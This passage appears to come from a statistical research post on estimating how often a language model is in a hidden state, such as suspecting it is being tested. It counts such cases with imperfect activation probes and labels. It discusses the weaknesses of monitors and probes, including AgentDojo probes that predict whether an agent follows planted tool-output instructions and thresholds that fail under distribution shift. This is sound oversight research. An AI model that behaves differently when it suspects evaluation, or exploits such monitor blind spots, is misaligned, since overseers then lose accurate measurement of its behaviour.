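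The paper also estimates what true rate might lie behind a nonzero rate reported by such a check. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and an assumed false-positive rate between 0% and 5%, a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody had measured the false-positive rate, and the sensitivity was for recurring types of defect rather than for individual conversations.

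An evaluation-awareness probe could fail in the same way if its threshold is set too high, and so could a sparse feature that stays at zero because a narrower feature activates instead. Before reporting that a state never occurs, researchers should run the detector on transcripts that resemble those in the count and where they have good reason to think the state occurs. If the detector flags none of those either, its zero on the main set is not evidence that the state is absent.

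## Using labels from the population being counted

The Rogan-Gladen estimator takes its error rates from a validation set, so it goes wrong if the probe's error rates differ on the transcripts being counted. An analyst who can label ordinary transcripts can avoid this risk by labelling a random sample of the 10,000 being counted and using the probe only to make the estimate more precise. A random sample contains blatant and faint cases in roughly the same proportions as the full set, so the analyst doesn't need error rates from elsewhere.

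### Prediction-powered inference

The share of a random sample that is in the target state is already an unbiased estimate of the prevalence. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, improves on it by using the probe's flags on all the transcripts:

estimated prevalence = labelled mean + λ × (probe rate on all units − probe rate on labelled units)

The labelled mean is the share of labelled transcripts that are in the state. The probe rates are the shares of transcripts that the probe flags, and λ is a weight the analyst chooses.

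Suppose the analyst labels 500 random transcripts and finds 9 in the state, or 1.8%. The probe flags 13 of these 500, or 2.6%, but only 2% of all 10,000. By chance, the sample has too high a share of flagged transcripts, so it probably has too high a share of cases as well. With λ at 0.5, the adjusted estimate is 1.8% + 0.5 × (2.0% − 2.6%) = 1.5%.

Over many random samples, the probe's average rate on the labelled transcripts equals its rate on all transcripts, so the term in brackets averages zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. A probe that flags transcripts at random makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

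Setting λ to 0 ignores the probe, and the original method set it to 1. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. Choosing it from the same labels can introduce a small bias, which shrinks as the number of labels grows. For yes-or-no flags, the best λ is the share of flagged transcripts that are in the state minus the share of unflagged transcripts that are. In the running example, this is 51% minus 0.4%, or about 0.5. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error with 500 random labels.

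| λ | Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labels alone | 1.02 points |
| 0.5 | PPI with the best λ | 0.82 points |
| 1 | Original PPI | 1.01 points |
| 1 ÷ J, or 1.45 | Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same labels | 1.40 points |

The original version barely improves on using the labels alone because the probe makes 141 errors in 10,000 transcripts, almost as many as there are cases. These margins are rough, since 500 random transcripts would contain only about seven cases.

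### Comparison with Rogan-Gladen

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for AI judges. It proves that with many random labels, even the original PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

They also simulated sets of 2,000 items with a true prevalence between 10% and 90%. The judges had a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%, and each set had about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Choosing the best λ typically made the intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60% (J = 0.2), the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI with the best λ.

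One comparison used human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI with the best λ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. But each data set had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the standard formula those labels alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak and seem to have added little or nothing to the labels. PPI's intervals were narrower than Rogan-Gladen's because PPI doesn't divide by J, and dividing by a small J widens the intervals.

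An advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that an analyst can measure a probe's error rates once and reuse them for several models, provided the rates are the same for each. PPI needs new labels for every model, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why. If the labels come from one model and the count from another, the term in brackets has to account for the whole difference in prevalence between them. A difference of one percentage point in true prevalence changes the flag rate by only J points, so λ has to be 1 ÷ J, which turns PPI into Rogan-Gladen.

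Fiedler tested both methods on answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Qwen's error rates were used for both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was that Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With the same total number of labels split between the models, the PPI estimate was that Gemma was 15 points ahead, which is the right direction, but the interval of 6 to 24 points did not include the true gap.

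In maths the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The Rogan-Gladen estimate still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI's interval contained the true gap. A non-significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that error rates can be shared.

PPI is generally the better choice for an analyst who can label random transcripts from every model. Rogan-Gladen is still useful when researchers can produce known cases and non-cases, for instance with a model organism, but can't tell from an ordinary transcript whether the model was in the state.

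### Labelling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately

Random sampling uses most of its labels on transcripts that are obviously not in the state. The analyst can instead sample the flagged and unflagged transcripts separately and weight each group by its size:

prevalence = share flagged × share of flagged units in the state + share unflagged × share of unflagged units in the state

Epidemiologists call this a two-phase design. Surveys of dementia, for example, often give everyone a short screening test, then fully examine the people who screen positive and a sample of those who screen negative. Chaimowicz and Burdorf (2015) reviewed Brazilian surveys of this kind in *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*. In the three they trusted most, prevalence among people aged 65 and over was 7.1% to 8.3% before adjusting for the screening test's accuracy, and about twice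 that after.

In one of the three surveys, however, nobody had examined the people who screened negative, so the review assumed that 10% of them had dementia. They made up 86% of the sample, so more than half of the survey's adjusted figure came from this assumption.

In the running example, suppose the analyst labels all 200 flagged transcripts and finds the 102 true cases among them, and also labels 300 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts. Each labelled unflagged transcript represents about 33 unflagged transcripts, so each case found among the 300 adds 0.33 percentage points to the estimate.

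| Cases among the 300 unflagged transcripts | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.35% |
| 3 | 2.0% |

The true prevalence is 1.45%, and all three results could easily happen. The analyst would find no cases among the 300 about a quarter of the time, and three or more about 15% of the time. An analyst who finds none still can't rule out missed cases. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could be in the state, which would put the prevalence as high as 2.0%.

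*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes the same problem in cancer screening. In its example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan, and doctors also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. If five of those 40 have cancer, the scan's estimated sensitivity is 57%. If only one does, the estimate is 87%, and if none do, it is 100%. Cronin and Vickers argue that a robust method should not give such different answers when one patient's result changes.

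The variance is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. With 500 labels, that would put about 67 on flagged transcripts and 433 on unflagged ones. The margin of error would be 0.63 points, compared with 0.72 if every flagged transcript were labelled. The flagged group is varied but contains only 2% of the transcripts, so most of the uncertainty comes from the missed cases.

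### Sampling by score

The probe's scores can help find the missed cases, because many of them probably score just below the threshold. If the scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, the 980 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain about 35 of the 43 misses, and the other 8,820 contain about 8.

Suppose the analyst again labels all the flagged transcripts, but takes 120 of the other 300 labels from the high-scoring group and 180 from the rest. The margin of error then falls from 0.72 points to about 0.49. Each case found in the high-scoring group adds 0.08 points to the estimate. One found in the low-scoring group would add about half a point, but there is only a 15% chance of finding any. The benefit depends on the probe scoring missed cases higher than most other unflagged transcripts. If a whole type of case scores near the bottom, this design will usually miss it too.

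In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested similar designs on people's ratings of AI answers. As a simple starting point, they recommend dividing the items into groups by score, labeling the same proportion of each group, and taking the weighted average. Without this grouping, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for most of 19 question-answering systems. With ten groups, the best possible linear correction using the scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

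Allocating more labels to groups that looked uncertain halved the error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the system where it did worst, the automatic scores in the top group were almost all close to 1, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, even though people had rejected 23% of the group's answers. An analyst could make the same mistake by labelling very few of the transcripts whose probe scores are confidently low.

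The analyst can also give each transcript its own probability of being labelled and weight it by one divided by that probability, so a transcript with a 5% chance counts as 20. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used this kind of weighting to estimate how often models reported made-up behaviours, because raters had deliberately been shown more examples from rare categories.

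*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) combines such weights with PPI and makes labels more likely where a model's predictions are uncertain. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that this can be worse than uniform sampling if the model is confidently wrong. In the running example, labelling one case that the probe had missed would add 1,000 cases to the count and 10 percentage points to the estimate if that transcript had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being labelled.

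They address this by mixing the chosen probabilities with uniform ones. With 500 labels for 10,000 transcripts, an equal mix would give every transcript at least a 2.5% chance of being labeled, so no single transcript could add more than 0.4 percentage points to the estimate.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind at Pinterest. The system has run daily for more than a year and estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy.

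Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. A language model then labels the sampled items using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. Daily samples typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 items. Using the risk score increased the share of violations in the samples by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas.

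Because the score only affects which items are selected, a worse score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation where about 0.5% of views were violations. When they severely degraded the score, the intervals became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Relying too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. With the score raised to the fourth power in the simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. This was because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

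The language model's labels also contain errors. Because violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate most. Pinterest therefore adjusts its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while requiring a minimum sensitivity. Staff also check a random subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities, which lets them estimate error rates across views. These rates may differ from those on a convenient test set if widely seen or risky content is harder to label.

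Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. If the figure rises suddenly, the system relabels the same items, and experts check the most influential violations before anyone accepts the increase as real.

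This is a sensible policy for tracking trends, but up to about a tenth of an uncorrected figure could be false positives. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalences confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

### Wrong or missing labels

PPI and the weighted designs estimate how many transcripts the labellers would mark as being in the state. They correct for the probe's errors but not the labellers'. If labellers caught every case in the running example but wrongly marked 0.74% of the other transcripts, the estimate would centre on about 2.2% instead of 1.45%.

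People also tend to miss rare things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make. If labellers missed half the cases in the running example and made no other errors, the estimate would be about 0.7%.

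In a separate field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by giving people practice items that were 50% positive, although only 20% of the real items were positive. Sampling by probe score may help in a similar way, because it raises the share of positives among the items labellers see, but nobody appears to have tested this on transcripts.

For many internal states, such as suspecting a test, researchers have no reference label for ordinary transcripts. The most practical substitute may be whether the model wrote that it suspected a test. With that label, PPI would accurately estimate how often the model writes this. If the model suspects a test twice as often as it mentions one, the estimate will be half the true prevalence, however good the probe is.

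## Choosing a threshold, or estimating without one

When researchers can't label ordinary transcripts, they have to correct a probe's count with error rates from a validation set. Those rates change with the threshold, so the threshold affects the precision of the corrected count. A company that uses a probe to raise alarms sets its threshold by weighing missed cases against reviewers' time. The best threshold for estimating how often a state occurs can be quite different, and some methods need no threshold.

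### The best threshold for estimating a rate

Suppose a probe's scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for transcripts not in the target state and 2 for transcripts in it, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. (This probe is weaker than the one in the running example.) If the analyst knows the error rates exactly, the standard error of the corrected prevalence is

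standard error = √[A(1 − A)] ÷ (J × √n)

where A is the apparent prevalence and n is the number of transcripts. The table compares two thresholds on 10,000 transcripts.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | J | Standard error if true prevalence is 1.45% | Standard error if true prevalence is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 | 0.55 points | 0.70 points |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.34 points | 0.89 points |

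The strict threshold is better for estimating how often the rare state occurs, even though it misses most cases. At a prevalence of 1.45%, the loose threshold flags about 122 true cases and 1,564 false alarms, and chance variation in the false alarms makes the true cases hard to count. The strict threshold flags about 54 true cases and 98 false alarms. The analyst would need 2.6 times as many transcripts to get an equally precise estimate with the loose threshold.

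If 30% of transcripts are in the state, false alarms matter less and the strict threshold's low sensitivity matters more, so the loose threshold is better. The strict one would need 1.6 times as many transcripts to match it.

An alarm system might need the opposite choice for both common and rare states. If every false alarm triggers an expensive investigation, a company may insist on a 1% false-positive rate however common the state is. If a second model can review flags cheaply, the company may prefer the loose threshold for a rare but dangerous state. An analyst with the stored scores can apply a different threshold to the same transcripts to estimate how often the state occurs.

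Estimating the error rates doesn't change which threshold gives the smaller standard error for each state here. With a validation set of 500 non-cases and 200 cases, the standard error for the rare state is 1.3 points at the strict threshold and 2.4 at the loose one. For the common state, it is 3.1 at the strict threshold and 2.1 at the loose one.

*Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates* (Patrone and Kearsley, 2022) shows that an analyst can estimate prevalence without classifying individual items, by counting the scores that fall in a chosen region. Any region works if cases and non-cases fall there at different, known rates. The paper derives the best region in general, which is the one that minimises A(1 − A) ÷ J². In the bell-curve example, that region is all scores above about 2.4 for the rare state and above about 1.3 for the common one.

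The best region depends on the prevalence, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Patrone and Kearsley suggest guessing a region, estimating the prevalence and then updating the region. An analyst could do this on a pilot sample and leave that sample out of the final count.

Researchers in quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates class shares in unlabelled data, often use simpler rules. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) describes one that picks the threshold with the largest J and another that picks the threshold with a sensitivity of 50%. In the bell-curve example, these thresholds are 1 and 2. For the rare state, the 50% rule gives a standard error of 0.36 points, close to the best possible for any single threshold. Maximising J is optimal in this example only when half the transcripts are in the state.

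### Fixing the threshold on other data

The analyst should fix the threshold before seeing the scores of the transcripts to be counted. Each threshold gives an estimate with its own sampling error, so an analyst who tries twenty thresholds and keeps the highest estimate will probably overestimate the frequency. Using the same validation set to choose the threshold and to measure its false-positive rate causes a similar problem. A threshold set at the highest score among 100 non-cases produces no false alarms on those 100, whatever its true false-positive rate.

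Choosing a threshold from the survey data can complicate a correction. Katuwal, Thapa and colleagues (2024), in *Hepatitis E virus in the Kathmandu Valley*, fitted two bell curves to the logarithms of antibody readings from 923 people in Nepal. They put the threshold 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of the lower curve, where it best separated the two groups, and 44 people (4.8%) tested positive. They checked this threshold against the test kit's control samples and repeated the analysis with other thresholds. The kit's published sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 99% still can't safely be used to correct the count, because the threshold came from the survey itself.

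With enough known non-cases, researchers can certify that a threshold's false-positive rate is below a target. Gao uses a standard result for this. Set the threshold at the highest score among m independent non-cases, and flag only scores above it. If more than a share α of all non-cases score above that threshold, the chance that all m fell at or below it is less than (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

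m ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate | Non-cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a larger set allows a lower threshold, which catches more cases. With 100 non-cases, for example, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% target. Ten runs of one task count as a single non-case if the alarm system treats the task as the unit.

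The certified rate is an upper limit, so it is the wrong number to use in the Rogan-Gladen formula. A threshold set at the highest of 59 non-case scores has an average false-positive rate of about 1.7%, so an analyst who subtracted the certified 5% from the apparent prevalence would usually subtract far too much. The analyst should instead fix the threshold and measure its false-positive rate on a fresh set of non-cases.

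### Certified thresholds on new data

Gao tested certified thresholds on four tasks. One used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools whose outputs sometimes contain planted instructions. The probes read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model just after it processed such an instruction, and predicted whether the model would follow it. The agent attempted each case ten times.

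One probe, which averaged the activations over the model's input, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. At a threshold locked for a 5% false-positive rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. If the scores of the two classes were normally distributed with equal variance, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 64% at that false-positive rate. The comparison is rough because the AUROC was measured on attempts and the detection rate on cases. Still, detecting none of 38 cases is hard to reconcile with a true detection rate above about 9%.

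A second probe read only the last token, and its threshold failed in a different way. Gao had certified the threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but safe attempts set off alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. The rate was 20.0% for a monitor that combined this probe with information from the text. The certificate assumes that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. If they had, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time, so the assumption probably failed.

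An error of this size would ruin a prevalence estimate. The last-token probe detected 20 of the 38 unsafe cases, a sensitivity of 53%. If an analyst used that sensitivity and assumed a false-positive rate of 10% when it was actually 18.7%, the corrected prevalence would be about 20% in a population with no unsafe cases.

The AgentDojo test was small and used one type of attack, and results elsewhere were better. On a test of recognising high-stakes requests, a combined monitor with a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate detected 64% of them and flagged 0.7% of the others. On a test of predicting refusals, using requests absent from the training data, it detected 71% of refusals and flagged 2.1% of the other requests. The fourth task had only 23 independent non-cases for calibration, too few for even a 10% target, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms, which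 a reader could mistake for a false-positive rate of zero.

Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to perform well at strict thresholds. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its detection rate at the 10% threshold from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Retraining it separately for the 5% threshold made detection much worse, so the method isn't reliable. But the first result shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can be worse than another at a given threshold.

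### Comparing estimates at several thresholds

Analysts can check for this kind of failure without new labels by repeating the correction at several thresholds. Kloos and colleagues prove that if the error rates are known and hold for the transcripts being counted, the expected value of the corrected estimate is the true prevalence at every threshold. The estimates should therefore agree apart from sampling error. If they rise or fall steadily with the threshold, the error rates probably don't hold for those transcripts.

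The table shows what would happen in the bell-curve example if the analyst used the validation error rates after one group's scores had changed. It leaves out sampling error.

| Threshold | Non-cases score 0.2 higher (true prevalence 1.45%) | Cases score 0.5 lower (true prevalence 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 23.4% |
| 1.5 | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 18.0% |
| 2.33 | 3.3% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 12.5% |

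Non-cases might score higher because the new transcripts contain more exam questions, and cases might score lower because the model's suspicion is fainter. Both changes make the estimate fall as the threshold rises, but the strictest threshold is closest to the truth in the column where non-cases score higher, and the loosest is closest in the column where cases score lower. The check can therefore reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. Averaging the estimates wouldn't help, because the true prevalence lies outside their range in both columns.

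The check can also miss problems. If the true prevalence were 1.45% and cases scored 0.5 lower, the estimates would fall from 1.1% at a threshold of 1 to 0.6% at a threshold of 3. With 10,000 transcripts, sampling error could easily hide that trend.

Agreement between thresholds is only weak evidence that the corrected estimate is right, because some errors bias it by the same amount at every threshold. Suppose the probe can't detect half of the cases, so their scores follow the same distribution as those of non-cases. J is then half its assumed value at every threshold, and every corrected estimate is half the true prevalence. Or suppose 5% of transcripts are homework questions that aren't cases but score exactly like them. Every corrected estimate is then 5 percentage points too high.

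The estimates at different thresholds use the same transcripts and validation set, so their errors are related. To allow for this when judging a trend, an analyst can run a bootstrap and in each round record the difference between the estimates at a strict and a loose threshold. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, sampling error is unlikely to explain the trend.

Median Sweep, a method from the computer scientist George Forman, turns the comparison into an estimator. It calculates the corrected prevalence using each score in the data as a threshold, drops thresholds where J is 0.25 or less, and takes the median of the remaining estimates. The median limits the effect of a few extreme estimates, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects all the thresholds.

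Median Sweep is also poorly suited to rare states, because most of the scores it uses as thresholds come from non-cases. In the bell-curve example with a prevalence of 1.45%, more than half of its thresholds would flag over a third of non-cases. A single strict threshold would probably be more precise.

Kloos and colleagues propose Continuous Sweep, which fits a smooth curve to each group's validation scores and averages the corrected estimates over a range of thresholds chosen to minimise the variance. It beat Median Sweep in most of their simulations, but did worse when they fitted bell curves to strongly skewed scores. An analyst would need to check the fit especially in the upper tail, which determines the false-positive rate for a rare state.

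### Mixture models

A threshold discards information by treating all flagged transcripts alike. In the bell-curve example, a score of 2.34 is about 15 times as common among cases as among non-cases, and a score of 4 is about 400 times as common. A mixture model uses these differences. It assumes that the scores in the population are a blend of the two validation distributions:

density of score x = T × density among cases + (1 − T) × density among non-cases

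With a mixture model, the analyst chooses the prevalence T that makes the observed scores most probable. With 10,000 transcripts and known score distributions, this gives a standard error of about 0.27 points for the rare state and 0.63 for the common one. The better of the two thresholds gave 0.34 and 0.70. For the rare state, the strict threshold would need about 50% more transcripts to match the mixture model.

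Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*, compared mixture models with thresholds for COVID-19 antibody tests. They simulated surveys of 10,000 people in which 1%, 4% or 8% had been infected. Each simulated test came with 5,000 samples from infected people and 5,000 from uninfected people, and its AUROC was between 0.8 and 1.

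The Rogan-Gladen estimates were right on average, but when infections were rare or the test was weak, they varied widely and were sometimes negative. A Bayesian method with a threshold gave slightly high estimates in those conditions, probably because its prior treated all prevalences as equally likely. The mixture model's estimates varied less and had narrower intervals. When infections rose tenfold, from 1.5% to 15%, the threshold methods' estimates of the increase varied much more than the mixture model's, and some were negative.

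The mixture model restricts its estimates to between 0% and 100%, so it has the same upward bias near zero as a Bayesian estimate. The lowest rate that Bouman and colleagues simulated was 1%, so their results don't show how large this bias is when a state never occurs.

The method depends heavily on the control data. Bouman and colleagues counted a survey as successful if its estimate was within 25% of the truth and the truth was within two standard deviations of the estimate. For a 90% chance of success at an infection rate of 8%, they found these requirements:

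| AUROC of the test | People surveyed | Samples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.975 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

Extra validation samples can replace a larger number of survey participants. When the AUROC was below 0.9, even 10,000 participants and 5,000 validation samples of each kind were not enough.

Rare states need even more control data, because the estimate depends on the few non-cases with high scores. In the bell-curve example, only about 7 of 5,000 non-cases would score above 3. With 500 non-cases, probably one or none would, and the analyst would have to guess the shape of the tail. Bouman and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples the controls and refits both distributions before resampling the survey.

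Unrepresentative validation cases bias a mixture model as they bias a threshold. When Bouman and colleagues validated with only severe infections but made a fifth of the simulated infections asymptomatic, the model underestimated the total number of infections. Adding a third distribution for a kind of case missing from the validation set, and letting the model estimate its mean and size, removed the bias. A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the extra distribution improves the fit enough to justify it.

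The task was easier in the simulation than it would be with a probe, because the scores of severe cases and uninfected people didn't overlap and the statistical model already included the general shape of the missing distribution. A probe's scores might include an unexpected middle group, caused by faint suspicion of a test or by harmless prompts that resemble tests. Accounting for this group would improve the fit in either case, but it should count toward the prevalence only if the language model really suspects a test. Researchers would have to read some of those transcripts, and perhaps run further experiments, to find out.

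### Averaging probabilities

Many probes report a probability instead of a raw score. A probe is calibrated on a population if, for every probability it reports, the share of transcripts in the state among those given that probability equals the probability itself. For instance, of 100 transcripts given a probability of 20%, 20 are in the state. These transcripts add 20 to both the sum of the probabilities and the number of cases, and the two contributions are also equal at every other probability. The average probability therefore equals the prevalence, as Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*.

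The result holds only for the population on which the probe is calibrated. Researchers often train and calibrate probes on sets with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, because that makes good use of scarce labels. In the bell-curve example, such a probe gives non-cases an average probability of 22.5% and cases an average of 77.5%. The overall average is 50%, which is correct for the balanced set. The table shows what happens when only the share of cases changes.

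| True prevalence | Average probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 1.45% | 23.3% |

For the rare state, the average probability is 16 times the true prevalence. The probe assigns a 93% probability to any transcript that scores 2.33, regardless of how common the state is. That is correct if half of all transcripts are in the state, but if only 1.45% are, the correct probability is 17%.

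One remedy is to correct the average in the same way as a count, using the average probability among non-cases in place of the false-positive rate and the average among cases in place of the sensitivity. This gives (23.3% − 22.5%) ÷ (77.5% − 22.5%), or 1.45% before rounding. Another remedy is to recalibrate on a sample with a realistic share of cases, but small errors still matter. If the probe gave non-cases probabilities averaging one percentage point too high, the estimated prevalence would also be about one point too high.

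Whether to correct the average depends on what stays the same between the two populations. In *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, Card and Smith (2018) distinguish two situations. In one, the label shapes the text, as an author's identity shapes a book. If only the mix of authors changes, each author still writes the same way, so error rates carry over and corrected counts are appropriate. This is called prior probability shift.

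In the other situation, people assign the label after reading the text, as when they decide whether a post is hateful. If the posts change but the readers' judgement doesn't, the probability of each label given the text stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and the average of well-calibrated probabilities then gives the right proportion without correction. Card and Smith argue that most annotation projects in the social sciences fit this situation, although nearly all earlier methods assumed the first one.

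The difference can be large. Suppose the balanced probe gives an average probability of 23.3% on new transcripts. The prevalence is 1.45% if the probe's error rates have carried over, but 23.3% if its calibration has. If researchers could get labels for a random sample of the new transcripts, they could tell which estimate is right.

For probes, the choice depends partly on the reference labels. A belief that researchers train into a model precedes the text and helps produce it, which fits the first situation. A judge's verdict on a finished transcript fits the second. Evaluation awareness may fit neither well, because it arises from the prompt and then affects the response. New prompts could change how often it occurs, how strong it is, and what the transcripts without it look like.

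### Updating the probabilities

If prior probability shift is a reasonable assumption, an analyst can adjust every probability to the new prevalence while estimating that prevalence. Marco Saerens and colleagues published a way to do this in 2002, using expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique that alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with the prevalence in the validation set, T₀, as the current estimate T.
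2. Convert each transcript's probability to odds, multiply by [T ÷ (1 − T)] ÷ [T₀ ÷ (1 − T₀)], and convert back to a probability.
3. Average the new probabilities. The average becomes the new T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original probabilities, until T stops changing.

In the bell-curve example with a true prevalence of 1.45%, the estimate starts at 50%. With a very large sample, it falls to 23% after one round and 12% after two, then keeps falling toward 1.45%. If the probabilities are exactly right for the validation set, the method gives the same answer as the mixture model, but the analyst doesn't have to estimate the two score distributions separately.

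Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the likelihood has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so EM reaches the best-fitting prevalence. That estimate can still be wrong if the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Modern neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one number. In tests on image data, Alexandari and colleagues found that this can leave a systematic bias towards some classes, and that EM worked better when the calibration also shifted the log-odds. With two classes, this is Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset.

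They also recommend setting T₀ to the average calibrated probability on the validation set instead of the share of labelled cases. EM then returns its starting estimate if the two populations are the same. If T₀ were set to the share of labelled cases, a poorly calibrated classifier could produce an apparent change in prevalence where there was none.

EM has done well in comparisons. In the simulations by Kloos and colleagues, it had a lower error than the sweep methods in every condition, though it had the advantage of using probabilities calculated from the true score distributions. They also tested the methods on 5,000 sets of 250 product reviews, estimating the share of positive reviews in each set. EM's average error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for DyS, which matches histograms of the scores. Continuous Sweep did slightly worse than both.

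The ranking of methods varies between datasets. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, compared 24 methods on 40 datasets and found that none was best overall. Median Sweep and DyS were among the best for problems with two classes, and EM was among the best for problems with more. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reported a method that consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets.

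These results are encouraging for common states but less informative about rare ones. The simulations by Kloos and colleagues used prevalences of 30%, 50% and 90%, and an average error of 2.3 points would be larger than the prevalence in the running example. For a rare state and a few hundred known non-cases, a strict threshold fixed in advance is probably safer, because the analyst can measure its false-positive rate without modelling the tail. A mixture model or EM becomes more attractive with several thousand non-cases that resemble the transcripts being counted.

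## Estimating prevalence without trustworthy labels

Every method so far needs reference labels for at least some transcripts. Researchers often have no labels they fully trust, but they may have several detectors that are each partly right. Latent class analysis estimates the prevalence and every detector's error rates together, using only the record of which detectors flagged which transcripts. "Latent" means that nobody observes the state directly. Epidemiologists have used this method since about 1980 for diseases that have no error-free test.

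If two detectors make unrelated mistakes, they will rarely make the same one. So if they flag the same transcripts far more often than chance predicts, both are probably responding to the target state.

### Counting the unknowns

Two detectors divide a set of transcripts into four groups: those both flag, those only the first flags, those only the second flags, and those neither flags. The four counts must add up to the total, so only three are independent. The five unknowns are the prevalence and each detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, so many combinations of values fit the same counts exactly.

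In 1980 the biostatisticians Hui and Walter showed how to solve this problem. Running the same two detectors on a second population adds three independent counts but only one unknown, the prevalence in that population. Adding a third detector also helps, because it raises the number of possible result combinations from four to eight. Lewis and Torgerson use this kind of counting to check whether a study can estimate everything it needs to.

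| Design | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two detectors, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two detectors, two populations (Hui-Walter) | 6 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 |

### A worked example

We can add 10,000 transcripts from tests to the running example's 10,000 ordinary transcripts. The two detectors are the probe and a follow-up question to the model, at the end of each transcript, about whether the conversation was a test. The counts are invented.

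| | Tests | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2,243 | 86 |
| Only the probe flags | 617 | 114 |
| Only the question flags | 1,257 | 523 |
| Neither flags | 5,883 | 9,277 |

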